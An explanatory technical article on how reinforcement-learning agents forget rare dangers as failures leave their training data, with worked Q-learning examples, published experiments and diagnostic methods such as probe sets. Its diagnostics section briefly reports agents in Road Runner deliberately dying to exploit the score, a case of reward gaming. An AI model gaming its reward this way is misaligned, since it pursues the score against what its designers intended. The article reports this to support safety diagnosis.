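# How reinforcement-learning agents forget rare dangers, and how to prevent it

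## What a reinforcement-learning agent learns from, and what it can forget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play video games and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's knowledge is stored in a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. This creates a safety risk, because an agent can learn to avoid a danger and later stop avoiding it without anyone intending the change.

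A simulated car might earn reward for covering ground on a winding road. Early in training, it often enters one sharp bend too fast and hits the barrier. Crashing reduces its reward, so it learns to brake before the bend and stops crashing. Its engineers continue the training because lap times are still improving. After a long period without crashes, the car takes the bend at full speed and hits the barrier again, although nobody has changed the road, the reward or the program. The ordinary learning rule can produce this result even without a bug.

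### The learning rule

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation (here the car's speed and its distance from the bend). It takes an action, such as braking or holding speed, then receives a reward and observes a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards (Graham, 2023, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting makes distant rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1.

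Many agents pursue this aim using Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with good Q-values can choose the action with the highest one, called the greedy action. During training, most agents also sometimes act at random, because an agent cannot improve its estimate of an action it never tries.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects the estimates one step at a time. After each step the agent applies this rule:

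Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among all the actions a′ available in s′. So r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference each update removes. Because the new estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, an error in one estimate can spread to others.

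Suppose the car is approaching the bend fast, and its Q-values there are 8 for holding speed and 5 for braking. It holds speed, hits the barrier and receives a reward of −50. The crash ends the run, so no further reward can follow and the fresh estimate is −50. With α = 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × (−50 − 8) = −5.8, which lowers the Q-value of holding speed from 8 to 2.2. Braking, at 5, now has the higher Q-value, so this one crash has changed the policy. On the next run the car brakes, receives no reward for that step and reaches a slower state whose best Q-value is 6. With γ = 0.9, the fresh estimate is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which raises the Q-value of braking from 5 to 5.04.

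### A table and a network

What becomes of that 2.2 depends on where the agent keeps it.

The original form of Q-learning keeps a table with one value for every pair of state and action. Under the update rule in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), every pair except the one just tried keeps its old value. The value of 2.2 therefore stays the same until the car next holds speed on the approach to that bend, even if it drives ten million other steps in between.

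Watkins and Dayan also proved that the entries converge, with probability 1, to the true optimal values. The proof assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits, that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Read literally, the last condition requires the car to keep hitting the barrier forever. But a table can retain a warning even without the guarantee of convergence, because an entry changes only when it is updated.

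Tables also fail when there are too many states. If the car's state is a camera image, there are more possible states than atoms in the universe, and a table has no useful estimate for an image the car has never seen. A neural network avoids both problems by taking the state as input and computing the Q-values from its weights. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind built to play Atari games, works this way. The network has far fewer weights than there are states, so the states have to share them. As a result, a crash at one bend can also lower the Q-value of the same action at bends that look similar.

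*Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) places lookup tables and neural networks at opposite ends of a single scale. A lookup table cannot generalize, but its old entries stay intact when new information is added, whereas a standard neural network generalizes well but new information easily disrupts what it learned before.

The network's version of the update shows why. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, write it as

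θ ← θ + α [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where θ (theta) stands for all the weights together and y for the fresh estimate, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The gradient ∇Q(s, a; θ) gives, for each weight, how strongly the Q-value responds to a small change in it. The bracket is the same gap as before. The difference lies in what the rule moves. In a table it moves one entry. Here it moves weights, and every state whose estimate depends on those weights moves too.

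A toy version with two weights is enough to make the car repeat the crash. Suppose the estimate for holding speed is b + w·x, where x is 0 on a straight and 1 on the approach to the bend. After the crash, b = 9 and w = −6.8, so the estimate is 9 on a straight and 2.2 before the bend, as in the table. The car now brakes at the bend every time and holds speed only on straights. On a long straight far from the bend, it finds a faster line, which raises the value of holding speed there from 9 to 12.5. (The bend is many steps away, so discounting keeps nearly all of this gain from reaching the value of braking.) These updates all have x = 0, so they leave w unchanged and raise b to 12.5. The estimate for holding speed before the bend is now 12.5 − 6.8 = 5.7. The estimate for braking, which has its own weights, has risen gradually from 5.04 but cannot exceed its fresh estimate of 5.4. The greedy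 car therefore holds speed into the bend, although no update since the crash has involved holding speed there.

A real network has many more weights and could keep the two situations apart, but the data don't require it to. Extra layers don't solve the problem on their own. Lipton and colleagues point out that agents with deep networks and agents with simple linear estimates have much the same problem. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the assumption that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

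Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical set-up, such as DQN on Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" to mean the change that training on each small batch of examples causes in a network's outputs for states outside that batch. Churn is not always harmful, and Schaul and colleagues suggest it may even help by making the agent try actions it would otherwise have left alone. New experience soon corrects a bad change in states the agent visits often, but a bad change in its response to a rare danger goes uncorrected unless examples of that danger are still in the training data.

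### Where the training data come from

A network can hold the right estimates for both the straights and the bend, as long as it keeps receiving examples of both. French pointed out that a person who has learned about penguins can go on to learn about tractors without seeing more penguins, but a standard network needs to see penguins again or it may forget them completely. In most machine learning, engineers choose the examples and can keep including old ones. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour generates the examples, so they change as its policy improves.

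DQN and similar algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each entry records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. At every update, the program picks a small batch of entries at random, 32 in the original DQN. This lets the agent reuse each experience many times and avoids training on long runs of near-identical steps. Researchers call this off-policy learning because many of the entries come from earlier versions of the policy. Once the usual buffer is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. A buffer that holds a million steps will therefore contain no crashes if the agent has gone a million steps without one.

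A buffer that never discards anything only slows the forgetting. If the car crashed 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps, crashes make up one entry in a hundred, and with random batches of 32, a crash appears on average about once every three batches. If the car then drives without crashing until the buffer holds ten million steps, those crashes make up one entry in ten thousand, and one appears about every 300 batches. All the other batches pull the network's weights towards whatever suits safe driving. Lipton and colleagues point out that the states an agent's policy no longer visits shrink to a vanishing share of the training data, whether the agent learns from each step as it happens, from a sliding window of recent steps or from its entire history.

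Other agents learn on-policy, which means they learn only from rollouts, the fresh experience collected with the current policy. The program runs the policy for a while, uses the results to update the weights, discards the results and starts again. Many of these agents adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing by Q-values, but those probabilities also come from a network with shared weights. On-policy agents lose their examples of danger much faster. A batch of rollouts contains a crash only if the current policy crashed while producing it, so the examples that taught the car to brake are gone by the next batch. Random exploration produces a few new crashes, but designers commonly reduce the randomness as training goes on, and a single random action may not be enough to reach a danger several wrong moves away.

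An agent's data can lose one action in a situation but still include the situation. The car in the example still passes the bend on every lap, so its data covers the approach well but no longer includes holding speed there. If an agent learns to avoid a whole region, as when a robot stops going near a staircase, its data loses the states in that region and everything the agent experienced in them.

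### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when its training data no longer cover that material. The term goes back to McCloskey and Cohen's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989). They taught a network the sums that add one to a digit, then the sums that add two, and the network forgot the first set. According to French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), accuracy on the first sums fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent within ten, and to zero after fifteen.

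Those experimenters switched the training task themselves, whereas the car's data change because it has become good at a task that stays the same. This makes the forgetting harder to foresee, and there is no obvious moment to check for it.

Forgetting also differs from bad performance. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a loss of information that the learner held before an update, and stresses that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in its results. In the toy example, the estimate for holding speed before the bend climbs from 2.2 towards the estimate for braking, while the car still brakes on every lap. A chart of its reward would show no problem until the two estimates cross.

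In "catastrophic forgetting", the word "catastrophic" describes how thorough the memory loss is, not how serious its consequences are. A catastrophe is an outcome that the designers want the agent to avoid always or almost always. The designers decide which outcomes count, and the reward may reflect their judgement poorly. For example, an agent that occasionally crashes fatally can still earn a high average reward. A danger state is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps. Approaching the bend at speed is a danger state because the agent may then hit the barrier, which is a catastrophe. In many tasks the catastrophe ends the run, so the choices that matter are the ones the agent makes in danger states, while it can still brake.

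Lipton and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft Research brought the two meanings together in 2016. They used the name "Sisyphean curse" for the cycle in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, stops encountering it, forgets it and fails again. In Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it rolled back down each time. The researchers deliberately limited their question to whether an agent that had already been through several catastrophes could be relied on to stop repeating them, and did not ask whether it could avoid every catastrophe from the start.

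## How avoidance fades and the failure returns

The Sisyphean curse is a loop between an agent's policy and its data. In the 2017 version of their paper, Lipton and colleagues describe it in three steps. Training on data that include failures produces a safe policy. The safe policy then collects new data with few or no failures. Training on these data produces an unsafe policy, which fails, and the new failures start the loop again.

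Training on safe experience alone, such as ten thousand clean laps, does not teach a policy to drive into the barrier, but it no longer discourages the policy from doing so. Lipton and colleagues claim only that once failures disappear from the training data, nothing prevents the policy from drifting back towards them. Whether and how soon it does depends on what else is changing the network's weights.

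### How quickly failures leave the data

Suppose a full replay buffer holds 1,000,000 steps, 100 of which ended in a failure, and the program trains on random batches of 32. The chance that a batch contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 100/1,000,000)³² ≈ 0.0032,

or about 0.32 per cent. After another 1,000,000 steps without a failure, the chance is zero. With one batch per step, the program draws each entry about 32 times on average before discarding it. The original DQN trained only on every fourth step, which cuts the figure to eight. Whatever the agent learns from a crash, it has to learn from those few repetitions, and the lesson then has to survive millions of other updates to the same weights.

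In a buffer that keeps everything, the share of failures shrinks but never reaches zero. After 100 million steps, the 100 failures make up one entry in a million, and about one batch in 31,000 contains one. Between the millionth step and the hundred-millionth, the agent samples each failure about 147 times (32 × ln 100), but half of those draws happen before step ten million. By the end, it samples a given failure about once in three million steps. Schaul and colleagues found that policies churn quickly, so the policy can change a lot in the 31,000 updates between batches that contain a failure.

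### A hill with a cliff at the top

Lipton and colleagues built a toy environment called Adventure Seeker to show the cycle in a task with an easy solution. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is the player's position, a number s between 0 and 1, and each run starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, and the environment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the move. The reward on each turn is s, so it increases as the player climbs. If the player goes above 1 or below 0, it falls off and the run ends.

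The correct policy is to move right below a single threshold and left above it. The DQN, with one hidden layer of 128 nodes, quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling. But as training continued, it ended up moving right from every position. A player that does this walks off the top roughly 25 to 75 turns after it starts.

Lipton and colleagues blame the shape of the reward, and a rough calculation shows how. A player that hovers around 0.9 receives a reward of about 0.9 each turn, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its future is worth about 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. From 0.97, a move to the right takes the player to 0.98 on average, and it falls if the noise exceeds two standard deviations, a chance of about 2.3 per cent. Falling forfeits the 90, so the move carries an expected loss of about 0.023 × 90 ≈ 2 points. In return, the player stands 0.02 higher than it would have after a move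 to the left, for a few turns at most, which is worth a few hundredths of a point. Going left is much better, but only because going right risks a fall. If the falls are removed from the buffer, the only difference left is the few hundredths in favour of going right.

The rest of the data also favour going right, which is the correct choice for a player at 0.6 or 0.8. The buffer has few or no examples from beyond the point where the player now turns back, so the network's estimates there tend to continue the upward slope. The update rule then spreads the error to lower positions. An inflated estimate at 0.98 raises the estimate at 0.97, which raises the one at 0.96. As this continues, the turning point moves up the hill until it disappears.

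Lipton and colleagues suggest that a robot barber could face a similar problem. It earns more reward for a closer shave, which encourages it to press closer and at a steeper angle, but going slightly further than the best shave requires causes an injury.

### Cart-Pole and the constant failure rate

Cart-Pole is a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy would never drop the pole. Lipton and colleagues used the same small network, with five runs, and their DQNs typically suffered 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. The failures did not die out with training but settled at a constant rate per step. (With the danger model that the researchers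 proposed as a remedy, agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely on both tasks.)

Failures return in Cart-Pole even though the reward does not favour states near the danger, since every step earns the same wherever the pole is. Once the failures have left the buffer, every remaining entry has a reward of 1 and a next state from which the run continued. The update rule then pushes every estimate towards the solution of Q = 1 + γQ, which is Q = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. This value is the same for every state and both actions, so training only on successful balancing gradually shrinks the differences between the agent's estimates for pushing left and pushing right, which it needs to balance the pole.

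The rate is probably constant because forgetting and relearning balance each other, although this is an inference and not a measured result. Avoidance weakens when failures are scarce in the data, so failures become more frequent until the agent relearns to avoid them and they become scarce again. The rate settles where the two effects cancel, which cannot be at zero, because an agent that never sees failures forgets to avoid them. A single agent might still alternate between long safe periods and short bursts of failure. For example, if avoidance lasts 50,000 steps and relearning takes 20 failures over the next 1,000, the agent fails on average once every 2,550 steps, however long training continues. The average over several agents at different points in their cycles would look like a steady rate.

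An agent that never learned to balance properly would also fail at a constant rate, so the count alone does not prove that forgetting caused the failures. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) provide better evidence in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*. They trained agents on Cart-Pole without a replay buffer, using only the latest step for each update. None of their ordinary agents learned and kept a consistently good policy at any learning rate they tried. When they changed the same kind of agent so that each weight was continually pulled back towards its own earlier values, it balanced the pole perfectly in most cases. The change was designed to preserve earlier learning, so its success points to forgetting as the cause.

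Kaplanis and colleagues also suggest how a small lapse becomes a large one. While the agent balances well, it encounters only upright poles, and training overwrites its Q-values for tilted ones. Eventually an update causes a wrong push, and the pole tilts to an angle the agent has not encountered recently. The agent responds badly because it has forgotten what to do, and training on the unfamiliar experience can disrupt the policy further. By then the agent may be exploring too little to relearn quickly.

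### Why a larger penalty does not help

In both of these tasks, an agent that fails loses only its future reward. Lipton and colleagues report that adding a large negative reward for failing does not solve the problem for typical DQNs, because the Q-values stop discouraging the failure as soon as the penalized examples leave the buffer. A penalty's average effect on the weights is roughly its size multiplied by the share of failures in the data, so when that share is zero, even a very large penalty has no effect.

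Even while examples of the danger remain, the agent may not learn how large the penalty is. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) lists reward clipping among the tricks used in DQN. The original DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes a penalty of −1,000 indistinguishable from −1.

Without clipping, a larger penalty lowers the estimate further at first, but the warning lasts only a little longer. Suppose a penalty lowers the estimate in a danger state by 10 and, because the network shares weights, also lowers it by 9 in a safe state that looks almost the same. The agent still visits the safe state and corrects the estimate there by raising it 9. This also raises the estimate in the danger state by nine-tenths of 9, or 8.1, leaving only 1.9 of the original 10. A penalty a hundred times as large would leave 190 of the original 1,000, which is the same share. If correcting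 the estimate in each further lookalike state again removes 81% of what remains, the larger penalty outlasts the smaller one by only about three such states.

A penalty can be too small. Lange and colleagues trained an agent on a physical cart and pole, with a penalty of up to 0.01 for each step and 1.0 for hitting the end of the track. With their discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 at every step forever adds up to 0.5, so the agent could never do better by crashing early to stop the step penalties. If the crash penalty had been below 0.5, an agent that had not yet learned to balance would have done better by crashing. Even a penalty of the right size can lose its effect, though. In *Trial without Error* (2017), agents that received negative rewards for catastrophes learned to avoid most of them, but their failure rate then levelled off above zero.

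On-policy agents lose the penalized examples sooner. If each batch of rollouts holds 2,000 steps, a crash leaves the training data 500 times sooner than it would leave a buffer of a million steps. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this difference in simulated parking. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, lost an old manoeuvre right after the training task changed, while SAC, which uses a replay buffer, kept it until new data began to replace the old data. Lipton and colleagues tried expected SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, but it did not help.

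Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, saw something similar in a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting the boundary or another moving vehicle. The penalty for a collision was as large as the reward for reaching the target. The agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and Ferguson and Law suspected that it was forgetting crashes as they became rarer.

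### The cycle in larger systems

In the closest replication, *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive alone round a full circuit in the racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport, with a penalty for leaving the course. A lap takes about 1,200 steps, and as the agents improved, they very rarely left the track. With an ordinary replay buffer, an agent would then stay on course for several epochs (fixed stretches of training), start cutting corners again, return to safe driving and later repeat the mistake.

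In the second thousand epochs, about 25 per cent of the policies tested with the ordinary buffer left the track, compared with 11 per cent when the researchers reserved a small share of each batch for off-course episodes. Cutting corners saves time, so here too the agent earns more reward as it gets closer to the danger. The buffer in this experiment could hold ten million steps, or more than 8,000 laps. It probably still held some old penalties, which suggests that dilution alone can bring the failure back.

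Kompella and colleagues also found forgetting in a task where the agent's normal results would not have shown it. They trained agents to cross a grid with spikes and lava, always starting from the same corner, and regularly tested them from a square three cells away. Across 30 runs, agents with ordinary replay first learned to finish from the new square, then lost the ability. They hypothesize that the agents fit the usual route so closely that they lost their estimates for the spikes beside it.

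The pattern also occurs outside simulators. *Laboratory Experiments of Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Optics Control* (2024) describes a controller for adaptive optics, the technique telescopes use to correct atmospheric blur. If the controller trains only on recent data, it eventually forgets which actions work badly and tries them again, so its designers keep a permanent store of early data to prevent this.

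Other reports are harder to interpret. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023), the performance of a DQN with a buffer of one million steps fell sharply after about four million steps. The paper attributes the drop to old failures leaving the buffer. That is plausible, but the on-policy PPO agent kept no old failures and did not show a similar drop on the same task. This may be because PPO succeeded in only 73 per cent of its attempts, so its fresh data always included plenty of failures.

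### Collapse with the failures still in the data

An agent can also start failing again when its early failures are still in the training data. Lange and colleagues kept every step from their physical cart's training episodes and trained on the whole collection. In all five runs, the controller learned to swing the pole up and balance it within 120 episodes. After about 200 episodes, all five runs got worse, and most of the later policies dropped the pole, let it wobble or strayed from the middle of the track. The researchers also trained three new networks on a fixed set of 134 episodes, and two deteriorated in the same way. They compare the effect to overfitting but do not identify its cause. The result is consistent with measurements by Sanati and colleagues, who found that networks lose information even when the distribution of their training data never changes.

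An older guide, *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), warns that a DQN averaging over 400 points in the Atari game Breakout may average only about 200 after more training. One reason it gives, unrelated to rare events, is that an update can make the Q-values more accurate but the policy worse. Suppose the true values of two actions are 10 and 9, and the estimates are 7 and 4. If training moves the estimates to 9 and 9.5, both are closer to the truth, but the agent now picks the second action, which is worse.

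Work from 2026 on long training runs mostly describes kinds of collapse other than the repeat-failure cycle, in which each new failure teaches the agent to recover. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied agents in a simulated auction where the reward jumps abruptly. At one learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) counts a collapse in a simulated walking robot only if its score falls by at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak and stays down for at least four million steps. That is a sensible test for lasting damage, but it would miss an agent that crashes, relearns and crashes again a million steps later.

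*Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to fix software bugs, and dropped some tasks during training. Between steps 350 and 500, the model's reward on the dropped tasks fell by about ten points out of a possible 100. The training statistics covered only current tasks, so they did not show this decline. Some of the decline came from malformed or cut-off answers, which don't necessarily mean that the model had forgotten how to fix the bugs. The dropped tasks did not return to the training data, so the study measured forgetting but not a full cycle.

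### When the cycle should not appear

If engineers freeze an agent's weights, it can't forget what it has learned, but it also keeps any faults it has at that moment. In the Gran Turismo experiment, an engineer who froze a late policy at random would have had about a one in four chance of picking one that left the track. Lange and colleagues gave several saved policies longer tests before choosing one. A policy from episode 105 had looked fine in its single trial during training but dropped the pole in several of the longer tests.

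Continued exploration should also prevent the cycle if it produces enough fresh failures, but that can take a great deal of exploration, and outside a simulator those failures are real. Suppose a danger lies five wrong moves away and the agent has two actions, choosing between them at random 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrong move is then 2.5 per cent, and the chance of five in a row is about one in 100 million. Kaplanis and colleagues kept the exploration rate above zero on Cart-Pole and found that this did not solve the problem and could make learning less stable. On the physical cart, taking one action in 20 at random regularly made the pole fall during 20-second training episodes, even under policies that otherwise balanced it for minutes.

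In some tasks, an agent's experience stays varied even after it has learned to play well. In the game Catcher, the player moves along the bottom of the screen to catch fruit that falls from random positions. Kaplanis and colleagues found that ordinary agents learned the game and kept a good policy without a replay buffer. They suggest this is because good play in Catcher still takes the agent through many of the possible states, whereas good play in Cart-Pole confines it to a few.

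The cycle should also not start if the network generalizes the danger correctly from experience that the agent still gets. Suppose a car slides a little whenever it takes a gentle bend too fast. If its network represents what the gentle bends and the sharp one have in common, those small slides can keep it from forgetting what it learned from the crash. Designers can build such warnings into the reward. Lange and colleagues penalized agents more heavily in a strip just before each end of the track, and their agents hit the ends less often with the strip than without it. However, the later policies were still not fully reliable when they started close to an end.

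## How to tell whether an agent is forgetting a danger

An agent that stops crashing and later starts again may have forgotten the danger. It may also have been exploring at random or have learned that crashing increases its reward, or the track may have changed. Each cause needs a different fix. Putting old crashes back into the training data can help an agent that forgets, but not one that crashes because its reward makes crashing worthwhile. To find the cause, engineers need to keep records that show a lapse early and test the possible causes one at a time.

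### Records that show a lapse

Average reward is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose an ordinary lap earns 100 and a lap with a crash earns −50. One crash in every 1,000 laps lowers the average by 0.15, which is too little to notice among the normal differences between laps. Engineers should log the training step of every failure and plot the running total. If the agent has learned to avoid the danger permanently, the line goes flat. If it fails at a constant rate, the line rises steadily. If a single agent is going through the repeat-failure cycle, the line looks roughly like a staircase.

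Failures per step are a better measure than failures per episode (a complete run of the task), because episodes change in length as the agent improves. A Cart-Pole agent that used to drop the pole after 20 steps and now drops it after 200 still fails once per episode, but only a tenth as often per step. It also helps to count each kind of failure separately. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that named the curse, distinguish four catastrophes in Cart-Pole: the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either edge. An agent could forget one of these dangers while getting better at avoiding the other three, and the total failure rate would hardly change.

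The tests below also depend on records of whether the action before each failure was random or selected by the policy, the share of failures in the current training data, the weight of any penalty that changes during training, and the version of the environment. These records take up almost no storage.

### Building a probe set

Failures in the log are late evidence of forgetting, since the agent has already made the mistakes. A probe set, which is a fixed collection of danger states kept out of training, can give earlier warning. Engineers repeatedly check what the agent chooses to do in those states.

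The best time to collect dangerous states for the test is early in training, when the agent fails often. The program saves the states that led up to each failure, and the engineers keep those from which the agent could still have escaped. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand prevents it. Engineers can then name the catastrophic action in each saved state, and in a simulator they can check the label by restoring the state and trying every action. Other catastrophes have no single action that engineers can label. When a player loses a point in the video game Pong, for example, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Engineers then have to run the agent from the saved state many times and count how often it fails. If the policy has a memory, they also need to save the observations that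 came before each state, because the agent may respond to the same image differently depending on what it saw earlier.

At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the engineers compute the policy's probability of taking the catastrophic action in each probe state. A DQN doesn't output action probabilities, so they instead compute the margin, which is the best safe action's Q-value minus the catastrophic action's Q-value. In the toy example of the car, the margin fell from 2.8 just after the first crash to −0.3 just before the second.

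The chart should have a separate line for the worst probe state, because an average can hide it. If the agent gives the catastrophic action a probability of one in a billion in 199 probe states and 0.3 in one other, the average is 0.0015, which looks harmless.

It is easy to misjudge how often to check an agent, because its choices can change much faster than practitioners expect. Schaul and colleagues found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states. A probe set therefore needs some ordinary states as controls, chosen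 so that one action is clearly right. If the agent's choices change as much on the controls as on the danger states, the whole policy is unstable. If they change only on the danger states, the more likely cause is a lack of dangerous examples in the data.

Old test results also go out of date. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran situations that three simulated agents had met during training, this time with the finished agents. A humanoid that had to stay upright fell in 406 starting positions out of 10,658 where the log recorded a pass. Out of 5,162 situations, a car that drove from camera images left the road in 291 it had once handled and succeeded in only 227 it had once failed, so it did slightly worse overall than it had during training.

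Chance affects single runs, so forgetting may not explain all of those changes. If an agent had not changed and luck decided the close cases, passes would turn into failures about as often as failures turned into passes. The humanoid's counts, 406 and 439, are nearly equal. Running each probe state several times at each checkpoint distinguishes a real decline from chance.

Passing tests on old failures does not show that an agent is safe either. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) re-ran agents from the exact starting conditions that had made them fail in training. One of their five humanoid agents passed all of these tests but still fell when started from other positions. Probe states are kept out of the training data because an agent can learn to handle those particular states and remain unsafe in very similar ones.

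### The Pong test

Saunders and colleagues ran the clearest published test for forgetting. They penalized a Pong-playing agent each time it tried to move its paddle into the bottom of the screen, while a separate program blocked the move. The agent mastered the game but still attempted the move about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes.

There were two obvious possible causes. The agent's policy was stochastic, meaning that it chose each action at random according to learned probabilities, so it would occasionally take even a very unlikely action. The agent was also still learning, and the updates might have been weakening its avoidance. The researchers eliminated each possible cause in turn. They made the agent deterministic, so that it always took its most probable action, and they set the learning rate to zero to stop it from learning.

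| Learning | Policy | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | Deterministic | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Stochastic | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |

With learning on, removing the random sampling of moves raised the rate more than sixfold, which suggests that sampling was not the main cause. The rate may have risen because a stochastic agent occasionally tries the forbidden move while its probability is still low, and each penalty pushes the probability back down. A deterministic agent doesn't try the move at that stage, so the probability can rise without penalty until the move is the agent's first choice, and then the agent makes it every time.

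Stopping the learning lowered the rate under both kinds of policy. With the stochastic policy, it fell from 0.012 to 0.003, a difference of only about two standard errors. With the deterministic policy, it fell from 0.079 to zero, which is much less likely to be due to chance. The remaining 0.003 under the stochastic policy comes from random sampling, since a fixed policy that gives the forbidden move a small probability will sometimes choose it.

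The agent received penalties for its attempts throughout, so any forgetting while it learned happened despite regular reminders. The 0.012 is the rate at which forgetting and reminding balanced out. We can infer little from these figures about how fast avoidance would fade in an agent that received no penalties.

Saunders and colleagues also examined the network's action probabilities. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. At a single checkpoint near the low end, the agent would have looked safe. Suppose the probability is dangerously high at 5 per cent of checkpoints. A single check would then miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and it would take about 60 well-spaced checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The zero in the table likewise applies only to the weights that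 the researchers froze. The result could have been very different if they had frozen the agent when the probability was high, so the test is worth repeating from several checkpoints.

The researchers conclude that the results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting, but the learning-rate test shows only that continued updating causes the attempts, not that the updates do harm because dangerous examples are scarce. Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames, then held the distribution of the training data fixed, and the policy kept churning at a similar pace. Setting the learning rate to zero would also stop this churn, so the test does not rule it out as the cause.

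A branching experiment can test whether missing examples cause the drift. Engineers copy one checkpoint and continue training from it twice with the same settings, but give one of the runs a small, steady supply of old failures. If the danger states drift only in the run without those failures, the missing examples are the cause. If they drift similarly in both runs, something else is causing it.

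### Testing the other explanations

A changed environment is the easiest explanation to check. The engineers take a checkpoint that was safe a month ago and run it today. If it now crashes, the cause is outside the agent, because the checkpoint's weights haven't changed, and the engineers should look for a new road surface, a recalibrated sensor or a software update. If the old checkpoint is still safe and the current one isn't, the agent has changed.

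When random exploration causes a failure, the log shows that the program picked the preceding action at random. Such failures stop when engineers freeze the weights and turn off the randomness. If the agent has forgotten the danger, the policy itself selects the catastrophic action.

An agent may also fail because failing pays. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learn to let the pursuing Coyote kill them at a precise moment on the first level. This sends them back to repeat part of that level, where they score more than they would on the harder second one. In one run by Saunders and colleagues, the death rate rose to a high level after 16 million frames, when the agent discovered a new version of this trick. Earlier in the same run there had been brief spikes in deaths, but reward fell during those spikes, so they were not part of the trick. That is the observation to look for: reward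 falls when an agent lapses and rises when it has struck a bargain. (The Atari game Seaquest may hold a milder case, in which the agents of Lipton and colleagues seemed to accept more deaths late in training for a higher score.)

Engineers can compare the total reward of the failing checkpoint, penalties included, with that of an earlier safe one. If the failing checkpoint earns more, training has increased the reward as it should, and the reward function needs fixing. In the Pong test, the penalty was 46 points larger than the agents' best return in any episode, so they could not have gained by incurring it.

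Q-learning has a reputation for instability that has nothing to do with rare events. Its fresh estimate uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent would take it, and in combination with a neural network this can make the estimates oscillate or run away. Lipton and colleagues were testing this explanation when they tried expected SARSA, which replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the current policy would take:

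y = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy chooses action a′ in state s′. If the problem came from learning about a policy other than the agent's own, this change should have fixed it, but the problem remained. The Pong result is also evidence against that cause, because that agent learned on-policy and had no replay buffer.

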